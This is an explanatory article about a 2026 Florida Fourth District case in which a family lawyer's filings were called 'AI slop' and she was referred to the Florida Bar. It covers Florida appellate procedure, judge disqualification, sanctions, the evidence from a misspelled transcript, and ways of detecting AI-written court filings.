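# The Florida "AI slop" case: a lawyer's filings, her 82-page response and the referral to the Florida Bar

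## What do you need to know about Florida's courts and lawyers to follow the case?

Jaclyn Soroka is a Florida family lawyer who represented one side of a divorce case in Broward County and wanted the trial judge removed from it. In September 2026 the Fourth District Court of Appeal, the state appeals court that covers the county, refused to intervene. It described her filings as "AI slop" and ordered her to explain why it should not sanction her. She filed an 82-page response. On 21 October 2026 the court referred her for possible discipline to the Florida Bar, which investigates and prosecutes lawyer misconduct in the state.

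That outline follows Colliander (2026), *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp*, a report for the Swedish news site Realtid. The referral does not determine whether Soroka broke a professional rule. To understand what the court did decide, a reader needs to know who reviews a trial judge's rulings in Florida, how a party gets a judge removed from a case, and what an appeals court may do about a filing it considers abusive.

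### The district courts of appeal

Florida's trial courts are its county courts and circuit courts, and the circuit courts handle divorces. Above them are six district courts of appeal, which each cover a region and normally decide cases in panels of three judges. The Florida Supreme Court is the highest court in the state, but few cases reach it.

The Florida Bar's *Florida Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2025) set out which cases each appellate court can hear. A district court reviews trial courts' final orders and certain orders they make while a case is still running. It can also issue writs, which are direct commands to a lower court or an official. The Supreme Court must hear appeals in only a few classes of case, such as death sentences and rulings that strike down a state statute. It can choose whether to hear most of its other cases, but they must fall within listed categories, such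 as those in which two district courts have answered the same question of law differently. Voters approved that narrow role in March 1980, and the committee notes to the rules describe the district courts as the "courts of last resort for the vast majority of litigants".

A dispute over a judge's alleged bias therefore usually ends in the district court. In *West v. Bethel* (2025), for example, a man without a lawyer asked the Third District to remove a Miami-Dade judge. The Third District refused in March 2025, and the Florida Supreme Court declined to take the case in August.

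Appeals judges hear no witnesses and work from the trial court's record and the parties' filings, so their reading time limits how much they can decide. Under The Florida Bar's *Florida Rules of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2024), one factor in deciding whether a district court needs another judge is whether its current judges have enough time to research the law, read briefs and write opinions. The workload formula counts decided cases and weights them by type, based on a survey in which judges estimate how much effort each type takes compared with a typical case, which has a value of 100. According to commentary from 2006, a court is presumed to need help at 280 weighted cases per judge. Because each type has an average weight, a petition five times the usual length counts the same as any other petition of its type.

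The rules on briefs, the main written arguments in an ordinary appeal, encourage lawyers to be concise. An opening brief must contain a summary "condensing succinctly, accurately, and clearly" the argument in its body. The Florida Supreme Court added further requirements in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rules of Appellate Procedure*, decided in June 2026. Since 1 September 2026, lawyers have had to state, for each issue, where in the record the client preserved the point in the trial court and what standard the appeals court should use to review it. Petitions for writs come under a separate rule, but judges also need to find the question, the facts and the law in them easily.

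### Asking a trial judge to step aside

Disqualification is the removal of a judge from a case because a party reasonably fears that the judge is biased. *Rule 2.330. Disqualification of Trial Judges* (2026) sets out the procedure. The party must file a sworn written motion stating the specific facts behind the fear and the exact date on which the party or the lawyer discovered them. The lawyer must separately certify that the motion is made in good faith. Both steps must be completed within 20 days of the discovery. The Florida Supreme Court doubled the limit from ten days in *In re: Amendments to the Florida Rules of Judicial Administration* (January 2021). In the same opinion, it tightened a provision against the known tactic of bringing in a new lawyer to create a conflict with the judge.

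A judge who receives a first motion of this kind may not dispute it. The judge decides only whether it is legally sufficient, meaning that the stated facts, if true, would justify the fear. If it is, the judge leaves the case at once, without conceding that the allegations are true. If not, the judge denies the motion as legally insufficient and gives no other reason. If the judge does not act within 30 days, the rule treats the motion as granted.

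The party does not have to prove anything at this stage, but the motion must contain the whole case for removing the judge, and the fear must be one that a reasonable person would share. The Third District said in the *West* papers that general assertions and "subjective reactions to the judge's conduct" are not enough.

sunEthics' *Florida Judicial*, a digest of ethics decisions, includes recent rulings on when a judge must step aside. In 2024 the Fourth District held that a judge should have done so after conduct that included scolding a defence lawyer in front of the jury, to the jurors' laughter. So a judge's treatment of a lawyer can count as bias against the client. In August 2025 the Second District found no reasonable fear of bias where a judge had suggested that a lawyer "extricate" himself from a case in which the client's claim rested on a signature that the supposed signer had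 disowned under oath. The appeals court added that even unflattering remarks do not require a judge to step aside when they only reflect the judge's impressions of the case.

After a refusal, the normal next step is to petition the district court of appeal for a writ of prohibition, an order that forbids a lower court to continue with a case. The petition opens a new proceeding in the appeals court while the original case is still pending in the lower court. A party can instead wait for judgment and raise the refusal on appeal, but that is slow and may achieve little. The losing side in the 2024 case about the jury's laughter did this, and the Fourth District reversed an award of fees and costs but left the main judgment in place.

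On a petition for prohibition after a first motion, the appeals judges decide the same question as the trial judge, based on the same document, so a padded or confused motion hurts the lawyer's case in both courts. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Fourth District as calling Soroka's motion "legally insufficient, frivolous, and untimely". A motion that is insufficient or late fails under rule 2.330, but those defects don't expose anyone to a penalty. Frivolousness is more dangerous for a lawyer, because an appeals court may punish a frivolous filing made in that court.

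### Orders to show cause, sanctions and referrals

*Rule 9.410. Sanctions* (2026) lets an appeals court punish any violation of the appellate rules, or the filing of a document that is "frivolous or in bad faith". The court may act on its own motion, without a request from the other side, but only after ten days' notice. The possible sanctions include a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the proceeding, and making the offender pay costs or the other side's legal fees. The rule does not mention AI, and a frivolous petition can be sanctioned whether a person or a machine drafted it.

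A court usually gives the notice in an order to show cause, which tells someone to explain why the court should not take a stated step against them. *Hessert v. Hessert*, a March 2026 ruling by Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal, is a typical example. The judges had found non-existent cases in a petition by a pro se litigant, a person who conducts a case without a lawyer. They gave her ten days to explain why they should not sanction her and to file a copy of every real case she had cited, with the supporting passages highlighted. They said they were considering requiring a Florida lawyer to review and sign her future filings in the dispute. A court that issues such an order has not yet imposed a penalty and may still decide not to.

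Florida's judges were using this practice before chatbot cases arose. An order to show cause from a Florida District Court of Appeal (2022) struck a lawyer's motion and twelve appendices of nearly 3,500 pages for breaking the appellate rules and the rules for lawyers.

A sanction is a penalty that the court itself imposes, either on a lawyer or on a pro se litigant, someone who represents themselves. The Fourth District sanctioned a disbarred lawyer in November 2026, four weeks after the Soroka referral. According to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026), he had allegedly swamped a trial court with papers, many of which AI had written, and the Fourth District barred him from filing anything more in the case without a lawyer.

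A court can sanction a lawyer, refer them to the Bar, or do both. The District Court of Appeal explained in *Hessert* that Florida's code of judicial conduct requires a judge to take "appropriate action" on learning of a substantial likelihood that a lawyer has violated the professional rules. A judge can therefore refer a lawyer without finding that a violation occurred. The Bar then looks into the matter under its own procedure, and the referral itself carries no penalty.

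### AI slop, hallucination and three kinds of fault

People often use "hallucinations" and "AI slop", the two AI terms in this case, to mean the same thing. Rabb (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, writes of hallucinations "also known as 'AI slop'". The Soroka case makes little sense if the terms are treated as synonyms.

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model produces as if it were fact, such as an invented court case or quotation. The Florida Bar's 2024 ethics opinion on AI similarly describes hallucinations as inaccurate answers "that sound convincing". In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court wrote of content that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate", in a passage that Rumberger's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* reproduces. AI slop is a pejorative for low-quality text produced in bulk with AI. In court it means long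 and unfocused papers, even if every citation is correct, so a two-page motion with one invented case is hardly slop. Calling a filing AI slop also accuses its writer of using AI, which Soroka disputes. Wilkins reports that she told the legal news site Law.com that she does not use AI to generate court filings.

Sorting the filings by what is wrong with them is more useful, because a person can commit each of the following faults with or without AI.

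An **invented case** is a decision that a filing cites but no court ever made. In *Shiloh Friend v. Carlos Serpa, Jr* (2025), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal called such citations "phantom authority". Five of the thirteen cases in the *Hessert* petition were invented. The fault is serious but quick to expose, because a search of a legal database won't find the case.

A **false quotation from a real case** attributes words to a decision that do not appear in it. Searching a database for the case name will not catch this, so someone has to open the decision and compare the text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-Represented Plaintiff Files Lawsuit, Court Spots AI-Hallucinated Citations* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, covers a Second District ruling in which a lawyer had cited one apparently hallucinated case and misquoted two real ones. The court included all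 three citations in its order to show cause. A related error is citing a real case for a proposition it does not support, which accounted for another four of the thirteen citations in *Hessert*. To catch that error, the reader has to understand the decision as well as find it.

**A long argument can cite real cases and still be incoherent.** Every authority may exist and every quotation may match, but the filing still gives no coherent reason to rule either way. Mealey's' *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (2026) describes a July 2026 decision in which a Florida appeals panel complained of "nonsense" arguments and "legal double talk" in a pro se litigant's brief. A judge can't find this fault by looking up citations and has to read the whole filing. Deciding whether an argument is incoherent or merely weak is also a matter of judgment, unlike checking whether a case exists.

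Florida's newest rule on the subject took effect on 15 June 2026. Under this amendment by the Florida Supreme Court (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", which a reader can check. Incoherence still falls under older standards, such as the ban on frivolous papers in rule 9.410.

The September criticism of Soroka was mainly about incoherence and length. According to Colliander, her office has stressed that the court expressly did not accuse her of invented law or false citations at that stage. A false quotation came up later. She has admitted that one of her trial-court filings wrongly attributed a long passage to a real court's decision, which she blames on human error and time pressure.

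## What did the appeals court criticise in September 2026?

The dispute began in a Broward County divorce case, where Soroka represented one of the spouses and moved to disqualify the trial judge for bias. According to Colliander, Soroka alleged, among other things, that the judge had mocked her by mispronouncing her name. She cited misspellings of the name in a preliminary, unofficial transcript as evidence.

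Ridicule of a lawyer can support a client's fear of bias, as the Fourth District accepted in its 2024 ruling about the laughing jurors. But whoever prepares a rough transcript chooses its spellings, so the spellings are weak evidence of how the judge pronounced a name and even weaker evidence of the judge's motive.

The motion failed in the trial court, and Soroka asked the Fourth District to intervene. Her request was almost certainly a petition for a writ of prohibition, the usual next step. Florida's appeals courts pay little attention to what a party calls the document. In *Mahic v. State of Florida* (Sleet, 2026), for example, a man without a lawyer filed an ordinary appeal against a judge's refusal to step aside, and the Second District treated the appeal as a petition for prohibition and denied it.

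Judges Robert Gross, Spencer Levine and Caroline Shepherd decided Soroka's petition in mid-September 2026, and Reuters reported their opinion on 17 September. The case number appears to be 4D2026-2262, because the copy of the opinion that Wilkins links to has 2026-2262 in its file name. In the numbering that Florida's district courts use, "4D" stands for the Fourth District and "2026" for the year the case reached it.

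### The legal grounds for refusing

The judges called the disqualification motion "legally insufficient, frivolous, and untimely". It would have failed on those grounds even if Soroka had written it herself in clear prose.

The test for legal sufficiency takes the alleged facts as true, so the appeals judges did not need to decide whether the trial judge had mocked Soroka. They held that the account in her motion, even if entirely accurate, did not justify removing the judge. They made no finding that the trial judge had behaved well.

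"Untimely" refers to the 20-day limit, which starts as soon as a lawyer hears an offensive remark in the courtroom. The limit stops a party from holding back a grievance until the judge rules against them. It also penalises a lawyer who collects small incidents over several months in the hope that together they will look like bias, because the early ones may be out of time before the motion is ready.

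The judges also called the motion frivolous, which is a criticism of the lawyer as well as the argument. Lawyers often lose motions without doing anything wrong, but a motion is frivolous when it has no reasonable prospect of success and a competent lawyer should have seen that before filing it.

Florida's district courts often deny petitions of this kind in a line or two, without giving reasons, but these judges published an opinion and used much of it to criticise the writing.

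### "Gibberish" and clogged dockets

According to Colliander, the judges found Soroka's filings excessively long and unfocused, and said they contained "gibberish" that appeared to come from AI. Wilkins quotes them as also complaining of "frivolous, scattershot arguments". A scattershot filing makes many weak points in the hope that one will succeed, and the other side's lawyer has to answer each one in case it persuades the court.

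"Gibberish" is a harsher charge, because an opponent can't rebut a passage with no clear meaning the way they could a bad argument, and ignoring it is risky too. The judges joked that "an AI supercomputer would struggle to find meaning in some of the prose". They said a lawyer's arguments have to be "comprehensible to human readers", including the litigants, the courts and opposing counsel. In a divorce, the litigants are the two spouses, who have to live with the result and usually pay for the lawyers' time.

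It is less clear how firmly the court attributed the text to AI. In Colliander's account, the gibberish only appeared to be machine-made, which is an inference from the prose. Wilkins writes that the filings carried AI's "unmistakable imprint", but that is the reporter's phrase, not the court's. The criticism of the writing applies whether or not AI produced it, because incomprehensible prose fails the judges' standard.

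After discussing Soroka, the judges wrote about the courts in general. They said that people with and without law degrees can easily abuse AI to "crank out extensive and confounding documents" that cost the other side time and money. "Busy courts can drown in a flood of filings," they wrote, and abusive AI filing "clogs dockets and undermines the administration of justice". A docket is a court's list of pending cases, and when it is clogged, people in unrelated cases wait longer. The judges were criticising the abuse of AI and did not say that a lawyer who drafts with AI, and then cuts and checks the result, does anything wrong.

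A panel in West Palm Beach, where the Fourth District sits, had made a similar complaint in July, in its ruling about "legal double talk". The losing party had sued a lawyer after a failed property sale and then represented herself on appeal. Mealey's reports that the panel upheld an award of more than $65,000 in fees and costs to the lawyer. The panel took the "nonsense" in her brief as a sign of AI use and called AI-written briefs by litigants without lawyers a "growing problem" in Florida. It ordered her to explain why it should not bar her from filing without a lawyer.

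In Soroka's case the judges extended the complaint to a lawyer. "Courts expect more from an attorney," they wrote. When a pro se litigant floods a court with filings, the judges can require a lawyer to sign each one, on the theory that the lawyer will screen out the worst. The Fourth District did so in November to the disbarred lawyer who had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025. Hill quotes the panel as again condemning "abusive AI filing", this time as a "serious threat". Requiring a lawyer's signature makes little sense for Soroka, because she is a lawyer and already signs her own filings. That leaves the court to penalise her directly or refer her to the Bar.

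### The order to answer without AI

The judges gave Soroka ten days to explain why they should not sanction her and, Colliander reports, told her to write the response without AI. According to Wilkins, they also gave notice that they might refer her to the Florida Bar. They had not yet decided whether to do either.

In *Hessert*, the Sixth District had asked for copies of the cited cases. That request can expose invented cases, because a litigant can't produce a decision that doesn't exist. But no document can show that an argument made sense, so the judges in Soroka's case asked her for an explanation, which would also be a sample of her unaided writing.

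The condition was hard to enforce, because a court has no simple way to establish how a lawyer wrote a response. It is also harder to follow exactly than it sounds, because common word processors and legal research services now have AI features built in. As Colliander describes the order, it dealt with AI but did not address length, although length was a large part of the complaint. Soroka's response ran to 82 pages.

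### What Soroka said in September

Soroka disputed the premise of the order. "In all matters, I do not use artificial intelligence to generate court filings," she told Law.com, which published its article on 18 September. Wilkins paraphrases this as a denial that she used any AI to produce legal documents, but her statement is a little narrower. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to find arguments, summarise a transcript or polish a draft might honestly say that it did not "generate" the filing. Nothing in the statement shows that Soroka intended this distinction, and she may have meant that she writes everything herself. But the judges could not tell from it whether she had used AI in some smaller way, and they returned to the question in October.

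Her office gave a different defence to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog that covered the opinion the same day. According to Colliander, the office stressed that the court had imposed no sanction and that its criticism expressly did not concern invented law or false citations.

The first point was correct at the time. The second fits every passage of the opinion that Wilkins and Colliander quote. In those passages, the judges attack the motion's merits and timing and the quality of the prose, but they never accuse her of making up a case. Colliander also sees this as what sets the case apart from most AI scandals in American courts, which have usually involved fabricated decisions that a lawyer failed to check.

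This defence is limited, however. The court raised no false citations, but it may not have looked for them, and the false quotation in her trial-court filing became an issue only in October. Accurate citations also do not answer the judges' complaint that they could not follow what she had written.

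## What did the 82-page response say, and why was she referred to the Bar?

The Fourth District ruled on Soroka's response on Wednesday 21 October 2026. According to Colliander, whose account the next day drew on a Reuters report, the judges held that her 82 pages missed the point. They wrote that no competent lawyer should file a petition like hers in an appeals court, let alone one who presents herself as a certified specialist.

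In September, the court had ordered Soroka to explain why it should not sanction her. The judges complained that she instead defended the arguments they had already rejected. Their complaint is a little harsh, because one possible ground for a sanction was that her filings were frivolous, and a lawyer can hardly contest that without arguing that they had some merit. Listing many grounds also sometimes works. In *Ratner v. Cemoni* (2018), the Fifth District Court of Appeal found most of a litigant's allegations against a trial judge insufficient but accepted the last one.

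Still, the judges had also complained that they could not follow Soroka's writing, and defending the arguments does not address that complaint. A short, clear response would have helped her more than a long one, even if some of the 82 pages were attachments.

### Did she use AI?

The judges noted that Soroka did not deny using AI but avoided the question. She wrote that she had used her own judgment. She also said that she reads and weighs every word she files, checks it against its source and makes it her own.

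She had been more direct in September, when, as Wilkins reports, she told Law.com that she does not use AI to generate court filings. Her October statement is compatible with that, since a lawyer who writes everything herself also reads every word. But it would also be true of a lawyer who pasted in a chatbot's draft and checked it line by line before filing.

She gave a newspaper a denial but did not repeat it to the judges who were deciding whether to punish her. One possible reason is that a false statement to a court can itself lead to discipline, so a lawyer with something to hide would be more careful there. A more innocent possibility is that she thought the drafting method was legally irrelevant, since the rule on appellate sanctions does not mention AI and a lawyer answers for anything she signs. Or she may have believed that her sentence about using her own judgment was a denial.

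Her silence therefore does not prove that she used AI, but it was a poor choice because the judges had raised the subject and told her to write the response without AI. If the September denial was accurate, she could have repeated it in one sentence.

Soroka told the court that she had considered every word. The judges correctly replied that a lawyer who takes responsibility for a signed filing is still responsible for what it contains. Her statement rebuts the accusation that she passed on machine-written text without reading it. But her claim also covers the passages the judges called "gibberish," so she gave up the excuse that she had carelessly let a confusing draft through under pressure and would do better.

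### The misspelled names

Soroka cited a rough transcript as evidence of the trial judge's mockery. The transcript misspelled her name nine times, but it also misspelled nine other people's names a total of 61 times. It got the name of the child's court-appointed representative wrong 24 times.

Colliander does not say whether those 24 errors are among the 61. They probably are, since the representative is one of the other people in the case, but the comparison changes somewhat if they are not.

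| | If the 61 include the 24 | If the 24 are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Other people with misspelled names | 9 | 10 |
| Misspellings of their names | 61 | 85 |
| Average per other person | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Average without the child's representative | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Misspellings of Soroka's name | 9 | 9 |
| Her share of all the misspellings | 13% | 10% |

On either count, the transcript misspelled Soroka's name slightly more often than average. If the representative's 24 errors are part of the 61, it misspelled her name about twice as often as those of the remaining eight people. A defender could therefore fairly point out that the figures do not show her name was transcribed more accurately than everyone else's.

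They do show that the transcript was unreliable with names in general. Soroka's argument depended on the errors in her name being unusual, so that the judge's behaviour would be the natural explanation for them. But the errors affected ten or eleven people, one of them far more often than her, and a careless or unfinished transcript explains that without any mockery.

Raw counts are also weak evidence for either side because they leave out how often each name appeared. Suppose, for illustration, that the transcript contained Soroka's name 100 times and the representative's 30 times. The error rates would be 9% and 80%, and her complaint would look absurd. If her name appeared only ten times and the representative's 200 times, the rates would be 90% and 12%, and she would have a better reason to ask what had happened. It also matters who was speaking, because a misspelling in a passage where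 another lawyer says her name has no bearing on how the judge said it.

Even a high error rate in the judge's remarks would be weak evidence. Many court reporters type phonetically on a stenotype machine, and software turns their keystrokes into English. An unfamiliar surname often comes out wrong in the first draft, and the reporter corrects it before certifying the transcript. Because the typing follows sound, a misspelling can occasionally preserve a real mispronunciation, but the software can garble a name that the speaker pronounced correctly. An audio recording would settle how the judge said the name, and sworn statements from other people in the room would help.

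Mispronouncing a name also doesn't show bias by itself, since people often mispronounce unfamiliar names without meaning anything by it. To infer bias from the misspelling, a reader has to accept that the transcript recorded the sound faithfully, that the judge got the name wrong, that the judge did it to mock her, and that her client could reasonably fear an unfair hearing as a result. The transcript slightly supports the first two claims and doesn't support the others.

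The counts discredit the transcript as evidence for Soroka's claim, but they don't prove that the judge pronounced the name correctly. Soroka may have heard something at the hearing that offended her and looked for confirmation in the transcript afterwards.

The appeals judges had good reason to care whether the allegations were true, even though they had already refused to remove the trial judge. Nobody tests the allegations in a first disqualification motion. A decision from the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2025) quotes an earlier ruling on prohibition cases: "we do not resolve disputed issues of fact". If courts ignored false allegations, a party could remove almost any judge by inventing an insult.

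By October the judges were considering whether Soroka had behaved properly rather than whether the trial judge should leave the case. They no longer had to assume that her allegations were true and could compare them with the transcript she relied on.

### Did she know that the claim was false?

The judges called the evidence weak, but they also made a more serious accusation. Since Soroka said she had checked every word, they reasoned, she appeared to concede that she had knowingly made a false claim based on obvious typing errors. This is the most serious accusation in the decision, because deceiving a court is worse than misreading a document.

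The reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Soroka cited the transcript, so checking her claim meant looking at it. Anyone who looked at it properly would have found dozens of mangled names and understood that the misspellings were the transcriber's. Someone who knew that could not honestly present nine of them as evidence of mockery.

But each step is open to doubt. In Colliander's Swedish version, her statement is about the words she files. That may not cover every page of a transcript she cites to support one allegation. She may have searched the document for her own name, found nine errors and stopped.

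She could also have read the whole transcript and still misjudged it. Someone who already believes a judge has mocked her will notice her own name more than anyone else's, and may take each error as confirmation. That would be a bad mistake for a lawyer, whose job includes testing a client's suspicions and her own, but it would not be a lie.

Another part of the decision weakens the court's reasoning. Soroka admitted that one of her trial-court filings contained a long false quotation. If she let that through, she does not reliably check every word against its source. The judges could hold her to her claim of diligence or treat it as an empty boast, but her admission makes the claim harder to use as proof of what she knew about the transcript. Exaggerating her diligence would be a fault, but a different one from knowingly making a false accusation against a judge.

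The judges wrote that Soroka *appeared* to concede the point, which suggests they saw some uncertainty. Colliander does not report that she explicitly admitted knowing the claim was false.

The Florida Supreme Court decided a comparable question eight days later, on 29 October. Law360's *Fla. High Court Finds No Atty Misconduct Over PACER Snafu* reports that the court ruled in favour of a lawyer accused of knowingly making false statements about why he had missed a client's hearing. The justices found that he may have been "sincerely confused" about why PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, had not notified him.

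Soroka could make a similar argument, although her position is weaker. It is easy to be confused about why a computer system failed to send a notice, whereas the evidence against her reading of the transcript was in the transcript itself, and a search for one or two other names would have found it. Honest confusion would answer the charge of dishonesty, but it would not make filing the allegation competent, and the judges could criticise her carelessness without establishing what she believed.

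### The false quotation

The false quotation is the strongest part of the case against Soroka because she admits it. In a trial-court filing, she attributed a long passage to a decision that did not contain it, and she blamed human error and time pressure. Colliander writes that the decision came from "the same court". This most likely means the Fourth District, since trial lawyers normally quote appeals court decisions as authority. If so, the judges were reading a passage that Soroka had wrongly attributed to their own court.

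Time pressure does not explain where the passage came from, though it is a believable reason for failing to check a quotation. Lawyers in a contested divorce work to short deadlines, and a motion to disqualify a judge has to be ready within 20 days.

Human error could explain that in several ways. A lawyer might copy a passage from one decision and attribute it to another, or take it from an opponent's brief without noticing that the brief was quoting something else. In both cases the words have a real source, which the lawyer can usually find afterwards. A lawyer might also mistake a summary in her own notes for the court's language. That would produce a quotation that exists nowhere else, although the mistake is easier to make with a sentence than with a long passage.

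Giving the judges the passage's real source, or the notes she had copied it from, would therefore have supported Soroka's account far better than a general reference to human error, but Colliander doesn't mention either.

The judges clearly suspected AI, writing that until AI, and until this case, they had never come across lawyers who "hallucinate" quotations that do not exist. Their experience is relevant because judges read many briefs and would remember long invented passages. If human lawyers almost never produce such passages and chatbots often do, finding one makes AI more likely. But an unusual human mistake is still possible, and the judges reported no direct evidence of how she prepared the filing.

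Their remark can only describe their own experience, because another Florida court had dealt with the same fault more than a year earlier. In *Clerk of Circuit Court and Comptroller, Hillsborough County v. Rangel* (2025), a lawyer admitted to "fictitious quotation blocks" and apologised, but the Second District Court of Appeal still referred him to the Bar.

*Rangel* suggests that a more contrite response might not have saved Soroka from a referral. The Second District was equally strict about invented authorities in *Russell v. Mells*, also in 2025. According to the law firm Rumberger, that court held that not intending to mislead anyone is no excuse, and that lawyers must read what they cite. In its *Hessert* opinion, the Sixth District quotes a passage on what happens when a lawyer cites imaginary authorities: "we are compelled to refer that lawyer to the Bar".

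Those rulings make Soroka's explanation look inadequate even if it is entirely true, because a lawyer who makes an honest mistake under time pressure has still failed to open the decision and check the quotation. However, they do not bind the Fourth District as its own decisions do, and *Russell* concerned authorities cited to the appeals court itself, whereas Soroka's false quotation appeared in a trial-court filing.

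It also contradicts her statement that she checks every word against its source, because the source does not contain the long quotation she filed. She may have meant to describe only her more recent filings, or her normal practice, from which this was a lapse. Without that qualification, her statement was wrong for at least one document.

The admission also changed her public defence. After October, her office could no longer say that her filings contained no false citations, a claim it had used to distinguish her case from those of lawyers who had failed to check their quotations.

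### The referral

The court referred Soroka to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. Colliander reports no fine, award of legal fees or restriction on her future filings in the October decision, although the appellate rules allowed the judges to consider such penalties. The Bar must now decide how to handle the matter.

A referral needs less proof than a penalty, because a substantial likelihood of a violation is enough. The admitted quotation alone could plausibly meet that standard, especially given how the Second District had treated similar conduct. The judges could ask the Bar to investigate Soroka's conduct without proving that she used AI or knew her accusation against the trial judge was false. Both remain suspicions, though the judges expressed the second strongly.

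The court issued the decision with a notice that it would not become final until the time for requesting a rehearing had passed or the court had dealt with any such request. A party can request a rehearing to have the same judges reconsider something they overlooked or misunderstood. The notice is routine and does not suggest that the judges had doubts. The Fifth District printed much the same words at the top of *Ratner* in 2018.

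Florida's appellate rules normally allow 15 days to request a rehearing, which would put the deadline at 5 November. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no news reports of a request or of any step by the Bar. That is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because reporters could miss a request on the court's docket and the Bar normally keeps the early stages of an investigation confidential. Soroka did not answer Reuters' questions about the October decision.

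## Can a court tell that a filing was written with AI, and does it have to?

The Fourth District referred Soroka to the Bar without establishing whether she had used AI. A few kinds of evidence could have nearly settled the question, but Soroka, not the judges, had most of them.

### What a court can go on

An admission is the best evidence, because lawyers know how they wrote their own filings. Colliander, citing Reuters, reports that the number of lawyers who admit careless AI use has grown since the first American sanction three years ago. But many of them shift some of the blame. In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a Florida lawyer blamed a freelance paralegal, and another lawyer said malware had changed the cases in his document. Soroka has made no such admission, and told Law.com in September that she does not generate filings with AI.

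Leftover chatbot text is nearly as good evidence of AI use. A brief might include a chatbot's offer to make the argument more persuasive, which no lawyer would write to a court. This proves only that some of the text passed through a chatbot, which could be one paragraph or the whole brief. Nobody has reported leftover chatbot text in Soroka's filings.

Invented cases are also strong evidence of AI use. In *Russell v. Mells*, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, the Second District wrote that a non-existent case had "most likely" come from a generative AI program. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* lists six rulings on false citations or quotations, including *Hessert*. It describes AI as the likely cause of the errors in all six but allows that a person could have made them unaided. Colliander reports no invented citations in Soroka's case.

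Her case involves a false quotation, which is weaker evidence of AI use because it can have an ordinary human cause. Counting false quotations in briefs filed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would help test the judges' impression that AI introduced them. Other judges have left open whether AI was the cause. Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Florida called a motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst". In July the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, referred a lawyer for possible discipline because he could not explain how defective quotations got into his brief. Law360's *11th Circ. Refers Atty For Discipline Over Suspected AI Entries* describes the AI use only as suspected.

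A document's metadata, the hidden information stored in the file, rarely helps. It usually records the word processor and the time of saving, which look the same whether the lawyer typed the text or pasted it from a chatbot. A version history is more useful because it can show that a thousand words were added at once, though the lawyer could also have pasted them from their own notes.

The prompts typed into the chatbot would show much more, especially together with its replies, but they are hard to get. Futurism describes a lawsuit in which a couple submitted up to twelve filings a day, according to a lawyer in the case. When an opposing law firm asked them to share their prompts with the court, they refused, saying they were building a "proprietary" AI system that they planned to sell. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how lawyers can judge when to rely on AI, notes that at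 least one court in New York has treated a litigant's prompts as material prepared for trial, which gives them conditional protection. Soroka could make a similar objection, but there is no report that the Fourth District asked her for prompts or drafts.

### Judging by style

In September the judges had little evidence besides the prose. Style alone is weak evidence, and *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) offers a way to measure how weak. The study covers 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) filed in federal courts by people without lawyers. It scored them on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints filed before ChatGPT's release, 2.08% already scored high on all three, compared with 8.31% of those filed afterwards.

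If people writing without AI still produce complaints with all three signs at the old rate, they account for up to a quarter of the complaints that show those signs now. Their share could be higher if people have started to imitate the chatbot prose they read. Cohen-Sasson says the measure is a proxy and does not prove that any individual used AI.

The Fourth District complained of "gibberish", which is not one of those signs. Current chatbots mostly write smooth sentences, so incomprehensible prose is, if anything, slightly less typical of them than of a hurried person. But fifty pages of smooth sentences can still fail to make a coherent argument, and the judges may have meant that. The litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer describe filings of this sort in Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026). One opposing brief cited real cases but relied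 on a lawyer's declaration that did not exist. A lawsuit against one of their clients quoted terms that were not in the contract. Swick and Ganer treat such departures from the facts as the sign of AI drafting. They are a better clue than style, but a careless lawyer who adapts an old brief can make the same errors.

A sudden change in how a lawyer writes is more informative, because it is measured against the lawyer's own earlier writing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Counsel, You've Suddenly Gone All Literary on Me* (2025) describes a New York federal case where such a change drew attention. Soroka's filings from before November 2022 would allow the same comparison, but neither Colliander nor Wilkins reports that the judges made it.

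Some people recognise AI prose much better than others. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) tested 4,600 people on telling human-written personal profiles from AI-written ones, and they did barely better than chance. They trusted misleading cues, such as taking first-person pronouns as a sign of a human writer. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that the majority vote of five such users was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Neither experiment used judges or court papers. Reading briefs every day teaches a judge how lawyers write, which is different from knowing how chatbots write. The majority-vote result also may not apply to a panel of three judges, because they discuss a case before deciding it and so don't vote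 independently.

### How detection software works

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They use a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which gives each possible next word a probability. From these probabilities, the detector calculates the text's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each step. If the model gave every word in a passage a one-in-five chance, the perplexity is 5, and less predictable text scores higher. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so a low score suggests AI.

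This simple version works poorly on legal writing. Lawyers quote statutes and repeat standard tests word for word, and those phrases are highly predictable to a model trained on thousands of copies of them, whoever typed them. Newer methods correct for part of the problem. Binoculars, an open-source detector, compares the text's perplexity with how surprising one model's predictions for the same passage are to another model. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives that a model might have put in the same places.

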